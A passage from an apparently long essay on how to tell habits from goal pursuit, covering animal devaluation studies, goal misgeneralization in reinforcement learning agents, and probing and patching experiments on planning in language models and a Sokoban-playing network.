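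With more training, rats often keep pressing for food that they would refuse if it were in front of them. Bouton (2021), in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, reports that about 360 rewarded presses can be enough when rats press freely over long sessions. But when rats could earn food only during a 30-second tone, and only half of the tones brought food, they still pressed less for devalued food after about 1,054 rewarded presses. When every tone brought food, pressing became a habit, even though the total number of rewards was the same.

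Bouton suggests that animals stop attending to what they are doing once the reward becomes predictable. That can't be the whole explanation, because rats that used the appearance of the lever itself as their cue formed habits whether or not the food was predictable. Unexpected rewards or a move to a different box can also make a rat's habitual pressing depend on the food's value again. An action that looks like a habit in the box where the rat learned it may therefore look like the pursuit of a goal in another, which is a reason to run the test in the table's last row.

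*Instrumental Actions*, a set of lecture notes on the philosophy of behaviour, argues that even a rat's habitual lever press happens in order to get food, because habits exist to bring about outcomes that were rewarding in the past. "In order to" can be used that way, but it then describes how the habit arose and gives no reason to expect the rat to look for another way to get the food if someone removes the lever.

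### When the need is still there

An animal or a person may also keep acting because the experimenter has failed to remove the need. In *Motivational control after extended instrumental training*, Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues trained hungry rats to press for pellets and then made them less hungry. This had no detectable effect on pressing unless the rats had already eaten the pellets when they weren't hungry. The rats apparently had to learn from experience that the pellets are worth less on a full stomach. Likewise, rats that learned to press while full did not press more when they first became hungry.

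This problem may explain much of the confusion about habits in people. In an experiment by Tricomi and colleagues, people pressed keys to earn two snacks and then ate one of them until they no longer wanted it. Those with one day of training cut back on pressing for that snack, but those with three days did not. This resembled the result from rats, but other researchers couldn't reproduce it. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* describes five failed attempts to create habits in people, including two that closely followed Tricomi's design.

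In two later attempts, most people kept pressing for the unwanted snack whether they had trained for one day or three. The experimenters concluded that people form habits in this task after a single day. In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) offer the simpler explanation that many of these people still wanted the snack. They knew they would not have to eat it on the spot, and they could save it for later.

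To test this, Vázquez-Millán and colleagues replaced the snacks with money and devalued one outcome by making it cost the participant money. They trained 55 students for one day and 52 for three. The length of training made no difference, and most students stopped working for the outcome that now cost them money. Those who carried on were more likely to have misunderstood the instructions about that outcome. When the researchers reanalysed the data from the two snack experiments, they again found more apparent habits where the devaluation had worked less well.

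I find this account of these experiments convincing, though it doesn't show that people lack habits. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues themselves think that habits appear when people have to respond before they have time to think. Anyone testing an artificial agent needs to check that it has registered the open door before concluding anything from its trip to the key.

### Giving the outcome away

Devaluation changes how much an animal wants the food. An experimenter can instead leave the food as attractive as ever and make the action useless for getting it. Liljeholm (2021), in *Agency and goal-directed choice*, gives the usual measure of how useful an action is:

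Δ*P* = *P*(reward | action) − *P*(reward | no action).

Suppose a rat gets food in half of the minutes in which it presses a lever and in none of the minutes in which it doesn't, so Δ*P* is 0.5. If the experimenter also delivers free food in half of the minutes without a press, Δ*P* falls to 0. The rat may be as hungry as before, but pressing no longer improves its chances, so a rat that presses to get food has no reason to continue. In the locked-door example, fetching the key raises the chance of reaching the goal from 0 to 1. If someone hands the agent a key first, the chance is 1 whether or not it fetches one, so Δ*P* is 0.

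*The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* describes three experiments that went further and made Δ*P* negative. For three days, pressing a key made a reward more likely, and then the experimenters changed the rule so that pressing made it less likely. The participants reduced their pressing as much as people with less training did. They may not have formed a habit, but the test may also have missed one, because people can learn the new rule from the rewards they get during the test, much as the rats with an aversion stopped pressing once the pellets came again.

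### Agents that went on after the use had ended

Reinforcement learning researchers faced similar questions when agents trained for one outcome pursued another. In CoinRun, a simple video game, the agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues always put the coin at the far right during training. When they later put it elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

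Langosco and colleagues made the wall at the end passable to test whether the agent was trying to reach it or just moving right. The agent reached the wall 114 times and ran through it every time. An agent pursuing the wall would have stopped there or come back. The training method also used a critic, whose predictions of reward were highest near the wall whether or not there was a coin. If the policy had been pursuing high predicted reward, it would have stayed at the wall.

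This makes moving right look more like a skilful habit than a subgoal. The agent dealt with new arrangements of obstacles, but it had met those kinds of obstacles in training. A better test of the first row would block the way right with a new kind of obstacle, so that the agent had to go left first.

Langosco and colleagues also proposed a score for distinguishing pursuit from a memorised route. It compares how probable a path is for an agent heading to some square with how probable it is for a device following arbitrary rules. They tested it on paths they had generated in a small grid, where a higher score meant the path was more likely to be an agent's. A path to the goal's former location scored above 0.99, while a path that got stuck because the starting square had moved scored 0.07. The score can't show whether an agent is pursuing the square for itself or as a means to something else,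 and they say it soon becomes impractical to compute in larger environments.

Their maze of keys and chests is closer to our question, because keys were a means to the reward. The agent kept collecting keys after it no longer needed them, so by the table's criteria keys were either a final goal for it or the object of a habit. It also tried to reach the pictures of its own keys in the corner of the screen. No route had ever led there, so this is evidence against a habit of following particular routes, but it may show only a tendency to move towards anything that looks like a key.

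Langosco and colleagues suggest that agents often learn such substitutes because they are simpler than the intended goal or come up more often than the reward. They compare this to evolution, which selected people for leaving descendants but produced people who care more about food and love.

### Training on the cases that tell goals apart

In these experiments, nothing in training distinguished the intended goal from the substitute. Later work has mostly examined how much variety in training is needed. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly improved results. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents learned to find coins anywhere in a level after training with coins spread over only its last fifth. Mazes required more variety. When Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese in a region near the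 top right corner, it kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large.

The agent in the paper *CoinRun* (2023) first trained on levels of the game CoinRun with the coin at the right. It then continued to learn on levels with the coin elsewhere, without any information about reward on those levels, and learned to go for the coin.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* explains mathematically why a substitute goal can survive training. Let α be the share of training levels in which pursuing the substitute can lead to a much worse result than pursuing the true goal. Scores run from 0 to 1, and training may stop once the average score is within ε of the best possible. If α ≤ ε, training can end with a policy that pursues the substitute everywhere. For example, suppose the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of mazes and training may stop within 0.01 of the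 best average score. A mouse that always runs to the corner loses at most 1 point in each of those mazes, or 0.01 on average across all mazes, so training can end with the mouse still doing this.

The paper's remedy uses *regret*, the best score possible in a level minus the score the policy gets. A second program looks for levels where the policy's regret is high, and training concentrates on those. A mouse that always runs to the corner has high regret in mazes where the cheese is elsewhere, so training soon includes many of them. The paper proves that if training gets within ε of the lowest possible worst-case regret, the policy is within ε of the best score on any mix of levels the second program could have chosen.

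In experiments, existing methods based on regret were better than ordinary training at preventing agents from learning the substitute goal, but they didn't always succeed. The guarantee also requires that the designers can generate levels where the two goals lead to different behaviour, and reward the right behaviour in them. For the agent with the key, they would have to include mazes where the door is already open and reward the agent for leaving the key alone.

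### A language model and a useless key

Arghal and colleagues tested a language model on a task very close to the locked-door example. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, a text drawing of a grid and asked it for one move at a time towards a goal square, in as few steps as possible. On grids without keys, the share of optimal moves fell from 97% on the smallest grids (7 squares by 7) to 79% on the largest (15 by 15), and from 100% in open grids to two thirds in dense mazes.

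They then changed 300 grids in four ways that left the difficulty the same: reflecting them, rotating them by 90 degrees, swapping rows with columns, and exchanging the start with the goal. None of these changes significantly affected how often the agent succeeded or how many of its moves were optimal, so its success didn't depend on one particular layout. But the agent could still have a habit that these averages don't show. Suppose it was better at going right than left. If goals lay to the right as often as to the left in the original grids, reflecting them all would help the agent on as many grids as it hurt, leaving the average unchanged.

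The experiments with keys removed the need directly:

| Grid | Picked up the key | Reached the goal | Optimal moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locked door on the way | 100% | 100% | 98.7% |
| Key but no door | 17% | 98.9% | 97.2% |
| Two equally short paths, key on one | 67.3% | 71.4% | 76.0% |
| The same two paths, no key | – | 75.5% | 74.3% |

The drop from 100% to 17% is what we would expect if the key was mainly a subgoal. But the agent didn't have to work out that subgoal itself, because the prompt explained how keys and doors work and told it to get the key first if a door blocked the path. The perfect score with the door therefore shows that the agent could follow this instruction, and the drop without the door shows that it usually recognised when the instruction didn't apply.

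The remaining 17% is harder to interpret. The agent picks up a key automatically by stepping on its square, so it can pick one up without making a detour. Arghal and colleagues also found that 75% of the agent's suboptimal moves took it closer to the key. But there were few such moves, and a suboptimal move in a grid might bring the agent closer to the key about half the time by chance.

The two-path grids give better evidence of a pull towards keys. Both paths were equally short, so the key should not have affected the choice of an agent that pursued only the goal. The agent took the key in about two thirds of roughly a hundred runs. Random choice would be unlikely to produce that result, though the agent may have preferred that path for some other reason. The success rate was lower with the key, 71.4% against 75.5%, but the difference is about four runs and could easily be chance.

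Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model has learned to associate keys with progress, as in video games, and doesn't always suppress the association. The pull towards keys would then be something like a habit. A weak final goal of having keys would produce much the same behaviour, and the experiments don't distinguish the two explanations, because they removed the need for the key without blocking the way to it. They also didn't supply the key in advance. An experimenter could easily do this by changing the line in the prompt that tells the agent whether it is carrying a key, while leaving the door locked.

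### Failures that come from a wrong map

An agent that walks the wrong way may have no goal, or it may have one but be wrong about where things are or lack the ability to reach it. Tests based only on behaviour often can't tell these cases apart. Arghal and colleagues originally wanted to hide parts of the grid from the agent, but gave up because the agent kept retracing its steps and entering known dead ends. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a stronger model at the time, made the same mistakes.

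To find out how the agent represented the grid, they trained probes on its activations from just before it began to reason. The probes classified each square as containing the agent, the goal, a wall or nothing. A small two-layer network was right about 70% of the time, but a linear probe was right only 39% of the time on grids of 11 by 11. The resulting maps located the agent and the goal to within about two squares on average, but often missed walls.

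Arghal and colleagues then worked out the best moves on each decoded map and compared them with the agent's moves. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real grid were right on the decoded map. This share ranged from 88% in fairly open grids to 37% in the densest mazes. So the agent may often have been heading for the goal using a mistaken map, and not every wrong move is evidence that it had no goal.

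That only partly answers the objection. In an open grid, two of the four moves are often equally good, so a wrong move could fit a blurred map by chance. The agent's moves also matched the real grid slightly better than the decoded maps, with about 87% optimal on the real grid and 82.5% on the maps. Some of the moves that look wrong on the maps must therefore reflect the probe's errors rather than the agent's. When Arghal and colleagues allowed several possible positions for the agent and the goal, the maps fitted the moves better than the real grid did, but this change also makes more moves count as correct.

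Arghal and colleagues also trained a decoder to read the agent's next ten moves from its activations. It got the next move right 41.5% of the time before the agent reasoned and 66.5% afterwards. Before reasoning, it got the next five moves all right 7.3% of the time, while guessing each move at random would succeed about 0.1% of the time. Random guessing is a weak baseline, because agents in grids often move in the same direction several times in a row. After reasoning, the next few moves became easier to decode, but longer sequences and the map became harder. They suggest that reasoning shifts the model's activations from the layout of the grid towards the choice of the next move.

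None of this shows that the agent uses the map. To test that, Arghal and colleagues made a second version of a grid by moving the agent or the goal, then patched activations from one version into a run on the other. Patching a single layer never changed the agent's move in 456 attempts. Patching all layers at once did change it, but only when they patched at the grid squares in the prompt or just before the answer. These results are weak evidence that the decoded map guides the agent. Replacing every layer's activations for the grid amounts to showing the agent a different grid, and replacing them just before the answer may only transfer the answer.

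## What decoding a future outcome from a network can show

Arghal and colleagues decoded an agent's next moves from its activations, but they could not tell whether the agent had planned those moves. A future outcome can be decodable just because the present leads to it. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give the example of a model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. Anyone who can decode the current number from the model's activations can work out all the later ones, but the model only has to add two each time, so nothing inside it has to represent 10 when it writes 4.

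This is a problem for some measures of planning. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) measures how much information a model's activations on a prompt carry about the activations it later uses to choose tokens. They carry the most information about the next few tokens, which the paper interprets as a short-range plan. But a counting model that started from a different number each time would presumably score well too. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) is stricter, requiring that part of the model's activity both encode a future token and influence whether the model produces it.

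### Information, use and error

In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, the philosopher Jacqueline Harding works out how to test a language model for the three conditions on internal representation: information, use and the possibility of error. Harding applies them to properties of the input, such as whether a noun is singular, but we can also apply them to a later output.

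A standard measure of the information that activations *h* carry about a property *Z* is

*I*(*Z*; *h*) = *H*(*Z*) − *H*(*Z* | *h*),

where *H*(*Z*) is our uncertainty about the property before we look at the activations and *H*(*Z* | *h*) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Suppose the counting model is equally likely to start from any of eight numbers. Our uncertainty about its fifth output is then 3 bits, and reading the first number removes all of it, so the activations carry 3 bits of information. If a model always writes the same word, its activations carry no information about that word, although a probe would predict it correctly every time. We should therefore compare a probe's accuracy with what we could have guessed without the activations. Harding points out that a probe with a low enough error guarantees that the information is there. A poor probe shows much less, since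 a better one might succeed.

To test whether a model uses its information about a property, Harding would remove that information, leave the rest of the activations unchanged, and check whether the model gets worse in the expected way. Suppose a model has to continue "the man with the children", and gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If removing the information about number changes this to 50% each, the model was using that information. If the model instead gives 99% to "was" and 1% to "were", its output has changed but it still favors a singular verb, so the experimenter has probably damaged something else.

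This test is hard to carry out properly. We don't know how the later layers decode the information, so removing what one probe can read may leave intact what the network uses. The same activations also carry information about many other things, which the change could also disturb. Harding's remedy, which real experiments can only approximate, is to check the change with many probes. All plausible probes for the property should become less certain, and probes for other properties should give the same answers as before.

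Harding illustrates the third condition with BERT, an older language model from Google. Suppose BERT wrongly labels "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and we suspect that its activations represent "waltzes" as a verb. We could change the activations so that probes classify the word as a noun. If BERT then labels the sentence as grammatical, the original activations misrepresented the word.

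A strict notion of information rules out such mistakes. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) describes the philosopher Fred Dretske's view that a state carries the information that something is so only if, given the state and certain background conditions, it is certain to be so. Such a state is never wrong, so representing something can't just be carrying information in Dretske's sense. The measure above allows for error because activations can reduce our uncertainty without removing it.

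Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, rejects the third condition. A driver whose map of Toronto shows only the highways correctly will do well on the highways, while a driver who holds an accurate map the wrong way round may get lost every time. Yetman concludes that accuracy alone doesn't explain success, and asks instead whether the system's use of the information makes its behaviour robust. That is a fair point about explanation, but the possibility of error is still a useful test. If a network acts on a state even when the state is wrong, that is good evidence that the network relies on it.

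Yetman also mentions a distinction that matters more for subgoals, between states that are supposed to fit the world, like a map, and states that the world is supposed to fit, like a shopping list. Harding's and Yetman's conditions are for states like maps. If a model's activations stand for the word "night" eight tokens before the model writes it, they could be a forecast of what it will write or a target it is working towards. In either case, they could carry information, affect the output and be wrong. An experimenter could test which they are by inserting words that make "night" a bad fit. A model with a forecast should switch to another word, while a model with a target should steer the sentence back to where "night" fits. A probe trained only on undisturbed text doesn't distinguish these cases.

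Hanna and Ameisen's definition of planning comes closer to this. It requires both *forward planning*, in which an internal representation of a later output causes the model to produce that output, and *backward planning*, in which the same representation shapes the earlier outputs so that the later one fits. For example, a model reading "The capital of Texas" may already represent "Austin", and ablating that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. This would be forward planning. It would be backward planning only if the representation also caused the model to write "is" first. That is unlikely, since "is" would come next whatever the capital was.

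### Why networks compute things early

A language model learns to predict the next token, but its activations also contain information about later tokens. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) proposes two explanations. In *pre-caching*, the network computes something now because it will help later, even if it is no use for the next token. In *breadcrumbs*, the network computes what helps with the next token, and this happens to help later as well. For example, a network might represent that a text is about cooking because this helps it predict "chopped", and the same information could help it predict "onions" three words later.

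Both explanations depend on how a transformer works. It processes each token at its own position, and a mechanism called *attention* lets each position read activations from earlier ones. What the network computes at one position can therefore affect its predictions at every later position. Training reduces the network's *loss*, a measure of how bad its predictions are, and the adjustment that comes from position *i* has two parts:

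adjustment from *i* = effect on the loss at *i* + effect on the losses at later positions.

*Myopic training* leaves out the second part. Later positions can still read the earlier activations, but training no longer shapes those activations to improve later predictions. A network trained this way can leave breadcrumbs, but training doesn't reward it for pre-caching. The *myopia gap* is the loss of the best myopic network minus the loss of the best ordinary one. Wu and colleagues estimated it by training both kinds of network and comparing their losses.

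They first built a task in which pre-caching should help a great deal. At each position *n*, the network receives a random number *x*ₙ and a switch, which is on with probability *p*. If the switch is off, the right answer is just *x*ₙ. If it is on, the right answer is

sin(10*x*ₙ₋₁) + sin(10*x*ₙ₋₂) + … + sin(10*x*ₙ₋₁₀).

The value sin(10*x*ₙ) is useless at position *n*, but the network may need it at any of the next ten positions. The network has only two layers. If the first layer computes each sine as the number arrives, the second only has to add up ten stored values. Otherwise, a single layer has to compute ten sines at once.

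| How often the switch is on | Loss, ordinary training | Loss, myopic training |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.096 | 1.10 |
| 10% | 0.016 | 0.97 |
| 30% | 0.0030 | 1.03 |
| 100% | 0.0074 | 1.26 |

Wu and colleagues divided each loss by *p* to make the rows comparable. A network that always answered zero would have a loss of 1.26, so the myopic network had learned nothing useful when the stored values were always needed. When the switch was on only 1% of the time, a given sine had about a 90% chance (0.99¹⁰) of never being needed, but the ordinary network still learned to compute it.

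Wu and colleagues used linear probes to confirm that the ordinary network was storing the sines. After the first layer, its activations contained sin(10*x*ₙ) but none of the earlier sines, and after the second layer they contained the earlier ones too. A linear probe can only take weighted sums of activations, and *x*ₙ and sin(10*x*ₙ) are almost uncorrelated, so the probes could not have computed the sine from *x*ₙ alone.

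Ordinary language gave a different result. Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI model with 124 million weights, on short passages of text. The loss was 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training, which means the ordinary model gave the right token a probability about 13% higher on average. A version that could read only the current token had a loss of 5.33, so the myopic model kept about 94% of the benefit of seeing the earlier text. Breadcrumbs therefore seem to account for most of what GPT-2 carried forward.

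Wu and colleagues also measured how much accuracy the ordinary model gave up to prepare for later tokens. They trained another network to predict only the next token, using past activations from the trained ordinary model. Its loss was 3.26, which was 0.02 lower than the ordinary model's, so the ordinary model gave up very little accuracy.

Among Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion weights, the gap grew with size, at least from 70 million upwards. Wu and colleagues concluded that pre-caching matters more in larger models. However, they took already trained models and continued training them in the ordinary or the myopic way, so the gap may partly reflect how well each model adapted to a change in its training. The largest model is also small by current standards.

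Multiplication gave clearer evidence of pre-caching. Wu and colleagues trained networks to multiply numbers of up to five digits, written backwards and filled out with zeros. Predicting the next zero takes no arithmetic, so any multiplication the network does at that point is for later predictions. Adding more zeros improved the ordinary network's accuracy, but the myopic network's accuracy on pairs of five-digit numbers fell from 39% to 5%. The ordinary network had apparently learned to calculate while predicting the zeros.

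### What later studies added

Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, identified another reason why a network may compute something it doesn't need for the next token. A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so a computation learned because it helps at one position may run at others too. They call this *circuit sharing*.

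Rofin and colleagues studied a network trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. At any point in a game, the contents of some squares don't affect which moves are legal next. Probes could still read those squares better than chance, though less well than the squares that mattered. The researchers traced how the network had learned to represent the irrelevant squares, and circuit sharing appeared to have contributed more than pre-caching. So a probe may find information at a position where it helps with neither the current prediction nor later ones.

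Rofin and colleagues got mixed results on language. Tiny networks trained on simple children's stories had a loss of 2.53 with ordinary training and 3.29 with myopic training, a gap about six times the one Wu and colleagues found in GPT-2. The gap may be larger partly because Rofin and colleagues also stopped later losses from training the weights that prepare a position's activations for later positions to read, which Wu and colleagues did not do. Probes could read parts of speech and other simple grammar about equally well from both kinds of network, so pre-caching was apparently not needed for those features.

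Rofin and colleagues then examined Gemma 2, a language model from Google. They removed features (patterns of activity that tend to correspond to recognisable concepts) one at a time and compared the effect on the next prediction with the effect on later predictions. They also trained a simple decoder to predict tokens up to five places further ahead. The decoder relied less on features that mainly affected later predictions. They took this as strong evidence for breadcrumbs and concluded that the ability to decode future tokens doesn't come from implicit planning.

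The evidence for breadcrumbs is good, but the conclusion about planning doesn't follow. Hanna and Ameisen tested a case where a model about to write "an accountant" has to settle on the noun before it can choose between "a" and "an". Representing "accountant" then helps to predict the next token, so myopic training would reward it, and Rofin and colleagues' method would tend to class it as immediately useful. Backward planning in general means letting a later word affect an earlier one, so a network could plan in this sense and have no myopia gap.

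In *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*, Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026) asked whether predicting the next token and preparing for later ones interfere with each other. They gave transformers an extra step after each token. In the first step, the network reads the token and stores activations for later positions. In the second, it predicts the next token. Only positions within the next 64 tokens can read the second step's activations. This design lowered the loss at all five sizes tested, by 0.042 in the smallest network (53 million weights) and 0.068 in the largest (1.7 billion).

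Much of the improvement came from the extra step itself. Monea and colleagues also trained networks that took the extra step but did both jobs in it, and these had a loss only about 0.02 higher than the networks that separated the jobs. The two jobs therefore seem to compete, but because the difference was nearly the same at every network size, these results give little reason to think that they compete more in larger networks.

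### Learned for later use and pursued now

The myopia gap tests whether a network learned a computation because of its later benefits, which is one sense of computing something "for the sake of" a later result. It does not test whether the trained network is working towards that result now.

The network learned to compute sin(10*x*ₙ) during training because later answers depended on it. But it finishes its work at position *n* before it receives anything from later positions, so it would compute the sine even if the sequence stopped there. The stored sine is therefore a step in the trained network's computation, like the carried 1.

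A computation that starts as a breadcrumb can also later become part of a plan. A model that learned to represent a text's topic because this helped it predict the next word might still use that representation to steer the text towards a particular ending. To find out whether it does, we have to intervene on the trained model.

### Rhymes at the line break

A rhyming couplet is a convenient test because the end of the second line depends on a word already in the model's input. Given a first line that ends in "fright", a model might end the second line with "night". It could choose "night" before starting the second line and then write a line that leads to it. Or it could write most of the line without having chosen a rhyme, then use "fright" near the end to pick a word that fits.

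Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested 14 models from the Qwen3 (Alibaba), Gemma-3 (Google) and Llama-3 (Meta) families. They had another language model write 1,200 couplets, removed the second lines, and had each tested model write its own. They then trained linear probes on 1,000 of the examples to predict the model's rhyming word from its activations, and tested the probes on the other 200. They focused on the activations at the line break, the last token before the second line.

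In the largest model of each family, probes did much better at the line break than at the tokens after it. They also did well at the last word of the first line, as one would expect, since that word determines the rhyme. The advantage of the line break over the next token tended to grow with model size. In Gemma-3 it rose from 11 percentage points with 1 billion weights to 38 points with 27 billion. In the smaller Qwen3 and Llama-3 models, with up to 8 billion weights, it was not clearly different from zero.

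To check whether this was true of all text, Ma and Rui trained similar probes on ordinary passages. At eight tokens ahead, about the average distance from the line break to the rhyme, these probes did no better than guessing from word frequency. So at the line break in a couplet, the models do carry information about a later word that they don't carry in ordinary text.

But the line break comes just after "fright", and attention lets the model copy information from that word to the line break. A probe could then predict "night" because both the activations and the later word depend on "fright", whether or not the model uses what it copied. Ma and Rui therefore used activation patching. They ran a model on two first lines that differed only in the last word, such as "fright" and "fear". They copied the activations at one position from the "fear" run into the "fright" run and counted how often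 the second line then rhymed with "fear". In one case, the patched model ended its line with "appear".

The experiment used five pairs of lines with 20 samples each. Replacing activations at the line break, one layer at a time, substantially changed the rhyme only in Gemma-3-27B. The effect was largest at layer 33, where 63% of completions took the new rhyme (95% confidence interval 48% to 78%). The interval is wide because the rate varied from 40% to 90% across pairs. Replacing activations at the last word worked well in this model's early layers but much less well from around layer 30, where the line break began to matter. In the largest Qwen3 and Llama-3 models, replacing activations at the last word was highly effective, while replacing them at the line break had almost no effect at any layer.

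Ma and Rui also replaced all the layers at a position at once. The table gives the share of completions that took the new rhyme, with 95% confidence intervals:

| Model | Patched at the last word | Patched at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% (67–83) | 1% (0–5) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% (66–82) | 2% (1–7) |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% (83–94) | 0% (0–4) |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% (77–91) | 67% (57–75) |

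In the other ten models, patching the line break produced the new rhyme at most 7% of the time. Probes had found rhyme information at the line break in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B too, but those models evidently took the rhyme from the word itself. In Harding's terms, their activations at the line break met the condition on information but not, in this test, the one on use.

To test whether any disturbance would change the rhyme, Ma and Rui replaced the activations with zeros, or with activations from an unrelated sentence about the weather. The new rhyme almost never appeared. They report these controls only for the last word, not for the line break. But patching the comma just before the line break in Gemma-3-27B also had almost no effect, and steering gave broadly the same results as patching. At the line break, steering produced the intended rhyme in 85% to 95% of Gemma-3-27B's completions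 at layers 30 to 40, and had no clear effect in the other two large models.

Ma and Rui then looked for the parts of Gemma-3-27B that bring the rhyme to the line break. Each layer contains many *attention heads*, components that read from earlier positions. Patching one head at a time had no measurable effect, so they ranked the heads in layers 27 to 45 by how strongly each one read, at the line break, from the first line's last word, and patched the top few together. Patching the top three had almost no effect, but patching the top five, all in layers 28 and 30, produced the new rhyme 46% of the time.

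In a stricter test, they let through only what these heads had picked up from the changed word. This produced the new rhyme 57% of the time, about 90% of the 63% rate they got by replacing everything at the best layer. Randomly chosen heads produced it 0% of the time, as did a control set of heads associated with the comma. They used only five pairs of lines, so the 90% is a rough estimate, and they might have picked out different heads with other couplets. Using more heads didn't help, and the rate fell to 32% with the top fifteen.

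This is good evidence that Gemma-3-27B's activations at the line break can determine its rhyme. The patched runs also show that incorrect rhyme information can affect the output, since the model rhymed with "fear" after a line ending in "fright". But Ma and Rui introduced that error, and they acknowledge that the activations might affect the rhyme only when inserted artificially. Ablating the rhyme information at the line break in ordinary runs would test this.

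Even if the model normally uses this information, it may not have chosen a word yet. Ma and Rui counted any word that rhymed with "fear", so the line break may hold only the sound that the second line has to end with. The five heads would then be copying a constraint forward, as the school method of addition carries a 1 to the next column, and the model could choose the word at the end of the line. Ma and Rui also didn't measure whether patching changed the words leading up to the rhyme, so their results don't show backward planning. To look for a chosen word, researchers could patch between two first lines with the same rhyme sound, where the model had ended one couplet with "night" and the other with "light". If the "night" couplet then ended with "light", and the words before it changed to suit, the line break would hold more than a sound.

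## Interventions on planning in game-playing and navigating networks

Ma and Rui looked only at the rhyme, but in a maze or a board game the path to an outcome is as easy to observe as the outcome. Experimenters can write a different destination or route into a network's activations and watch where the agent goes.

In *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues redirected an agent in a maze by editing the parts of its network that represented where its goal was. The agent evidently used that representation to navigate, but reaching the goal was the whole task, so we can learn little about subgoals from the experiment. In *Evidence of learned look-ahead in a chess-playing neural network* (2024), Jenner and colleagues found signs that the network of Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program, takes account of moves a few turns ahead. In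 *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bush, Chung and colleagues note that Jenner and colleagues did not look for a wider ability to plan. They looked for one in a network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban, and later studies have worked out much of how that kind of network plans.

### Sokoban

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a walled grid until every box is on a target. The player can't pull boxes, so a box pushed into the wrong corner stays there and the level becomes impossible. The levels in these studies have four boxes and four targets in an area of eight by eight squares.

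Guez and colleagues introduced the network's design in 2019. It is *recurrent*, meaning that it carries activations over from one move to the next. It runs through its three layers three times before each move. Each layer has 32 *channels*, each holding one number for every square of the board. The network learns by reinforcement learning. It has no built-in *world model*, a component that predicts the result of each action, and no built-in search through possible moves. Yet Guez and colleagues found that it solved more levels if it had to stand still for a few moves at the start, as one would expect if it used the time to plan.

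Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict two things about each square: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each prediction could be up, down, left, right or never. Each probe used only the 32 numbers that one layer held for that square, but it did far better than a probe that used the board itself. Adding the numbers for the neighbouring squares barely helped, so the network seems to store the information about each square in that square's own numbers.

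When the answers are drawn as arrows on the board, they usually join into routes from boxes to targets. Bush and colleagues watched these routes form in levels they had designed for the purpose. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, several at a time, until they met. In one level, a box's route first ran down a corridor that the box would have blocked, cutting the agent off from another box. Within a few passes through the layers, the route changed to a longer one that avoided the corridor. In another level, two boxes at first had routes to the same target, although one of them could reach only that target. The other box's route then switched to a different target.

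Bush and colleagues also added a wall, after the agent's first step, across the route a box was about to take. In all five of their examples, the arrows rearranged into a new route around the wall to the same target. When they instead removed a wall to open a shorter route, the arrows changed in only three of five examples. They conjecture that the network treats some routes as complete and stops looking for better ones. The two examples without a change don't count against the idea that the network pursues the target, since the old route still led there.

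The network also computes routes on boards that have no agent, where nothing can push the boxes. The route-finding therefore runs whether or not the route can be used, just as the school method of addition produces a carry even when there is no tens column to add it to. Finding a route in the activations is therefore not enough to show that the network is pursuing anything.

### Writing a plan into the network

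Bush and colleagues tested whether the agent follows these routes by writing new ones into the activations. Each possible output of a probe has a corresponding list of 32 weights. Adding the weights for "never" to the activations at a square makes the network represent that square as one the agent will not use.

The experimenters designed levels with a short route and a long route, either for the agent to reach the boxes or for it to push a box to a target. Without intervention, the agent took the short route. The experimenters marked the short route "never" and wrote a single arrow at the start of the long route. They counted a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the procedure with random weights of about the same size.

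| Edit | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's path, probe's weights | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's path, random weights | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, probe's weights | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random weights | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

Success rates for random weights varied widely between sets, but the probe's weights clearly did better. The routes therefore guide the agent, and the network can complete a route from one arrow. It is less clear what the agent was pursuing. The other three boxes started next to targets, so the fourth had only one sensible place to go. The edit's success also depended heavily on the "never" marks, especially for the agent's path, where it was far less successful without them.

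Another experiment comes closer to showing a subgoal. One box stands beside a target at the mouth of a corridor, and a second box and target are at the far end. If the agent pushes the near box straight onto the near target, it blocks its own way into the corridor and can't finish the level. It made this mistake in all 200 of these levels, but solved the vast majority when it was made to stand still for a few moves first. In a similar set of levels, the agent solved at least half of those with the shortest corridors without standing still, but needed to stand still for three moves to solve half of those with the longest. This fits a search that works back from the far end of the corridor one stretch at a time.

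Without giving the network extra time, Bush and colleagues then edited it to represent the agent later stepping onto the near target on its way into the corridor. The edit included nothing about the box, but when they made it in the second layer, the agent usually pushed the box out of the way and solved the level. The representation of a later move changed an earlier move so that the later one became possible, which is what Hanna and Ameisen mean by backward planning.

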